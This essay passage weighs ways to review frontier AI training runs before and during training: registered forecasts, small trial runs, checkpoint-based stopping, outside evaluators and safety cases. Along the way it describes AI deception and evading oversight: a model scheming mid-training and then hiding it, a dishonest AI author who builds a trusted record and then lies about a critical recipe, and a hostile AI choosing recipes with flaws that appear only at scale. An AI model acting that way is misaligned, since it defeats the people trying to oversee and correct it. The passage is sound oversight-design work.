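Checking a forecaster's accuracy takes many runs. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 recipes a 5% chance of failure. If that is right, about two should fail, and there is less than a 5% chance that five or more will. If the true risk is 20%, there is a 92% chance of at least five failures, so the record would usually show that the forecasts were too low. With five runs at that risk, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no failures. A developer does few frontier runs, so most of the record would have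 to come from smaller ones.

Registered forecasts have other weaknesses. If approvers reject a recipe, nobody learns whether the warning about it was a false alarm, unless someone tries some of the rejected recipes on small models. The scores also depend on the same tests that a model might pass for the wrong reasons. And a dishonest author could forecast accurately for years and lie only about the recipe that mattered.

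A trial run makes it harder to win approval through argument alone, because the approvers measure what a model trained on the recipe actually does. The trial can also catch effects that no reader understands, as Ye and colleagues found with many of the datasets in DSSE-1. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to gather evidence of alignment. The AI that wrote the recipe shouldn't run the trial or choose its tests. Even a well-run trial can miss problems that appear only in larger models, and a hostile AI would have a reason to prefer recipes with such problems.

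The approvers could initially allow only the first few percent of training, compare the early checkpoints with the registered forecasts, and stop the run if the two differ by more than an agreed amount. This uses evidence from the target model itself, which none of the earlier checks can. But it gives no protection against misalignment that appears late in training, so the approvers would need further checks later.

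### Proposals for reviewing training runs

Apollo Research's July 2026 proposal would give outside evaluators a regular role in training-run assessments, which examine how training shaped a model. Evaluators could test intermediate checkpoints; inspect the data, reward signals and recorded attempts; or review the developer's decisions during the run. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model could miss signs of scheming that appear partway through training and then become hidden, though it says it is very uncertain how likely this is.

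The data inspections are the part closest to forecasting. Apollo Research wants to know whether the model schemes in its actual training tasks, because the training could then be rewarding the scheming directly. It also thinks the source matters, because one faulty dataset is probably easier to fix than a weak pressure spread across hundreds of reinforcement learning environments. But the recorded attempts exist only once the run has started, and the proposal doesn't ask anyone to predict the result beforehand.

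Evaluators could help protect trade secrets by starting with the data used between two similar checkpoints that behave differently, or with data from an old run. They could also write grading instructions for the developer to apply to the data, and receive only the scores. A forecaster that reads the data could work under the same arrangement, although Apollo Research notes that people would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

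The reviews of decisions address the problem of repeated attempts. Developers often respond to bad behavior during a run by adding data or changing a grader. Each fix can be reasonable, but together they amount to optimizing against whatever revealed the problem. Apollo Research recommends that developers log what they saw and what they changed. An AI author could log its drafts in the same way, so that approvers could see how many forecasts came before the one in the proposal. Apollo Research says nobody yet knows how much of this optimization is acceptable.

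OpenAI has gone furthest toward a formal decision before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

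OpenAI's guidelines include both automated and manual reviews of datasets, and thezvi also lists analysis of prior runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognize tests. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. That person writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

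A registered forecast would fit well into that dissent. Its author could state, for example, how likely the run is to increase deception, and the company could later compare the estimate with the result. Analysis of prior runs could supply the records that forecasters need. However, current methods are a poor match for the guidelines, which concern reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. thezvi calls the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

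No developer appears to require a numerical forecast of a model's behavior from its training data before approving a run, though developers don't publish all of their internal rules. OpenAI at least has an interest in the method, since it helped fund Chen and colleagues' work and employs one of the four authors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. This makes sense given how weak forecasts are. Containment makes a missed problem less harmful, and if a miss becomes less than about eight times as bad as a delay, an all-clear from a forecaster that is 70% accurate can be enough to start a run.

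Outside evaluators are also getting some access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to pilot assessments with four organizations, including Transluce, where some of the DSSE-1 researchers work. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company to study questions including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised them relevant training data, checkpoints and records of its interventions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilots but says they fall far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had pledged. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

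Access alone does not ensure that a forecast affects the approval decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The developer could agree in advance what happens at each level of forecast risk, such as sending the recipe back if the probability is above 20%. This would prevent anyone from setting the limit after seeing the forecast.

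Plan A would let far more people make forecasts. If developers published their training data, many independent groups could read it, run small trials and register predictions, and an AI author couldn't test its recipe against all of them in advance. Developers would have to publish the data before the run for this to help an approver. Without the weights, outsiders couldn't use methods that depend on the target model's activations or gradients. The closest substitute that Chen and colleagues could try on closed models was to measure how often the model picks misaligned answers before fine-tuning, which had an AUROC of only 0.41 by itself. For reinforcement learning, outsiders would need the tasks and graders as well as any fixed datasets. Developers are likely to resist publishing, since Apollo Research's proposal is designed to keep training data, among other things, on their own computers.
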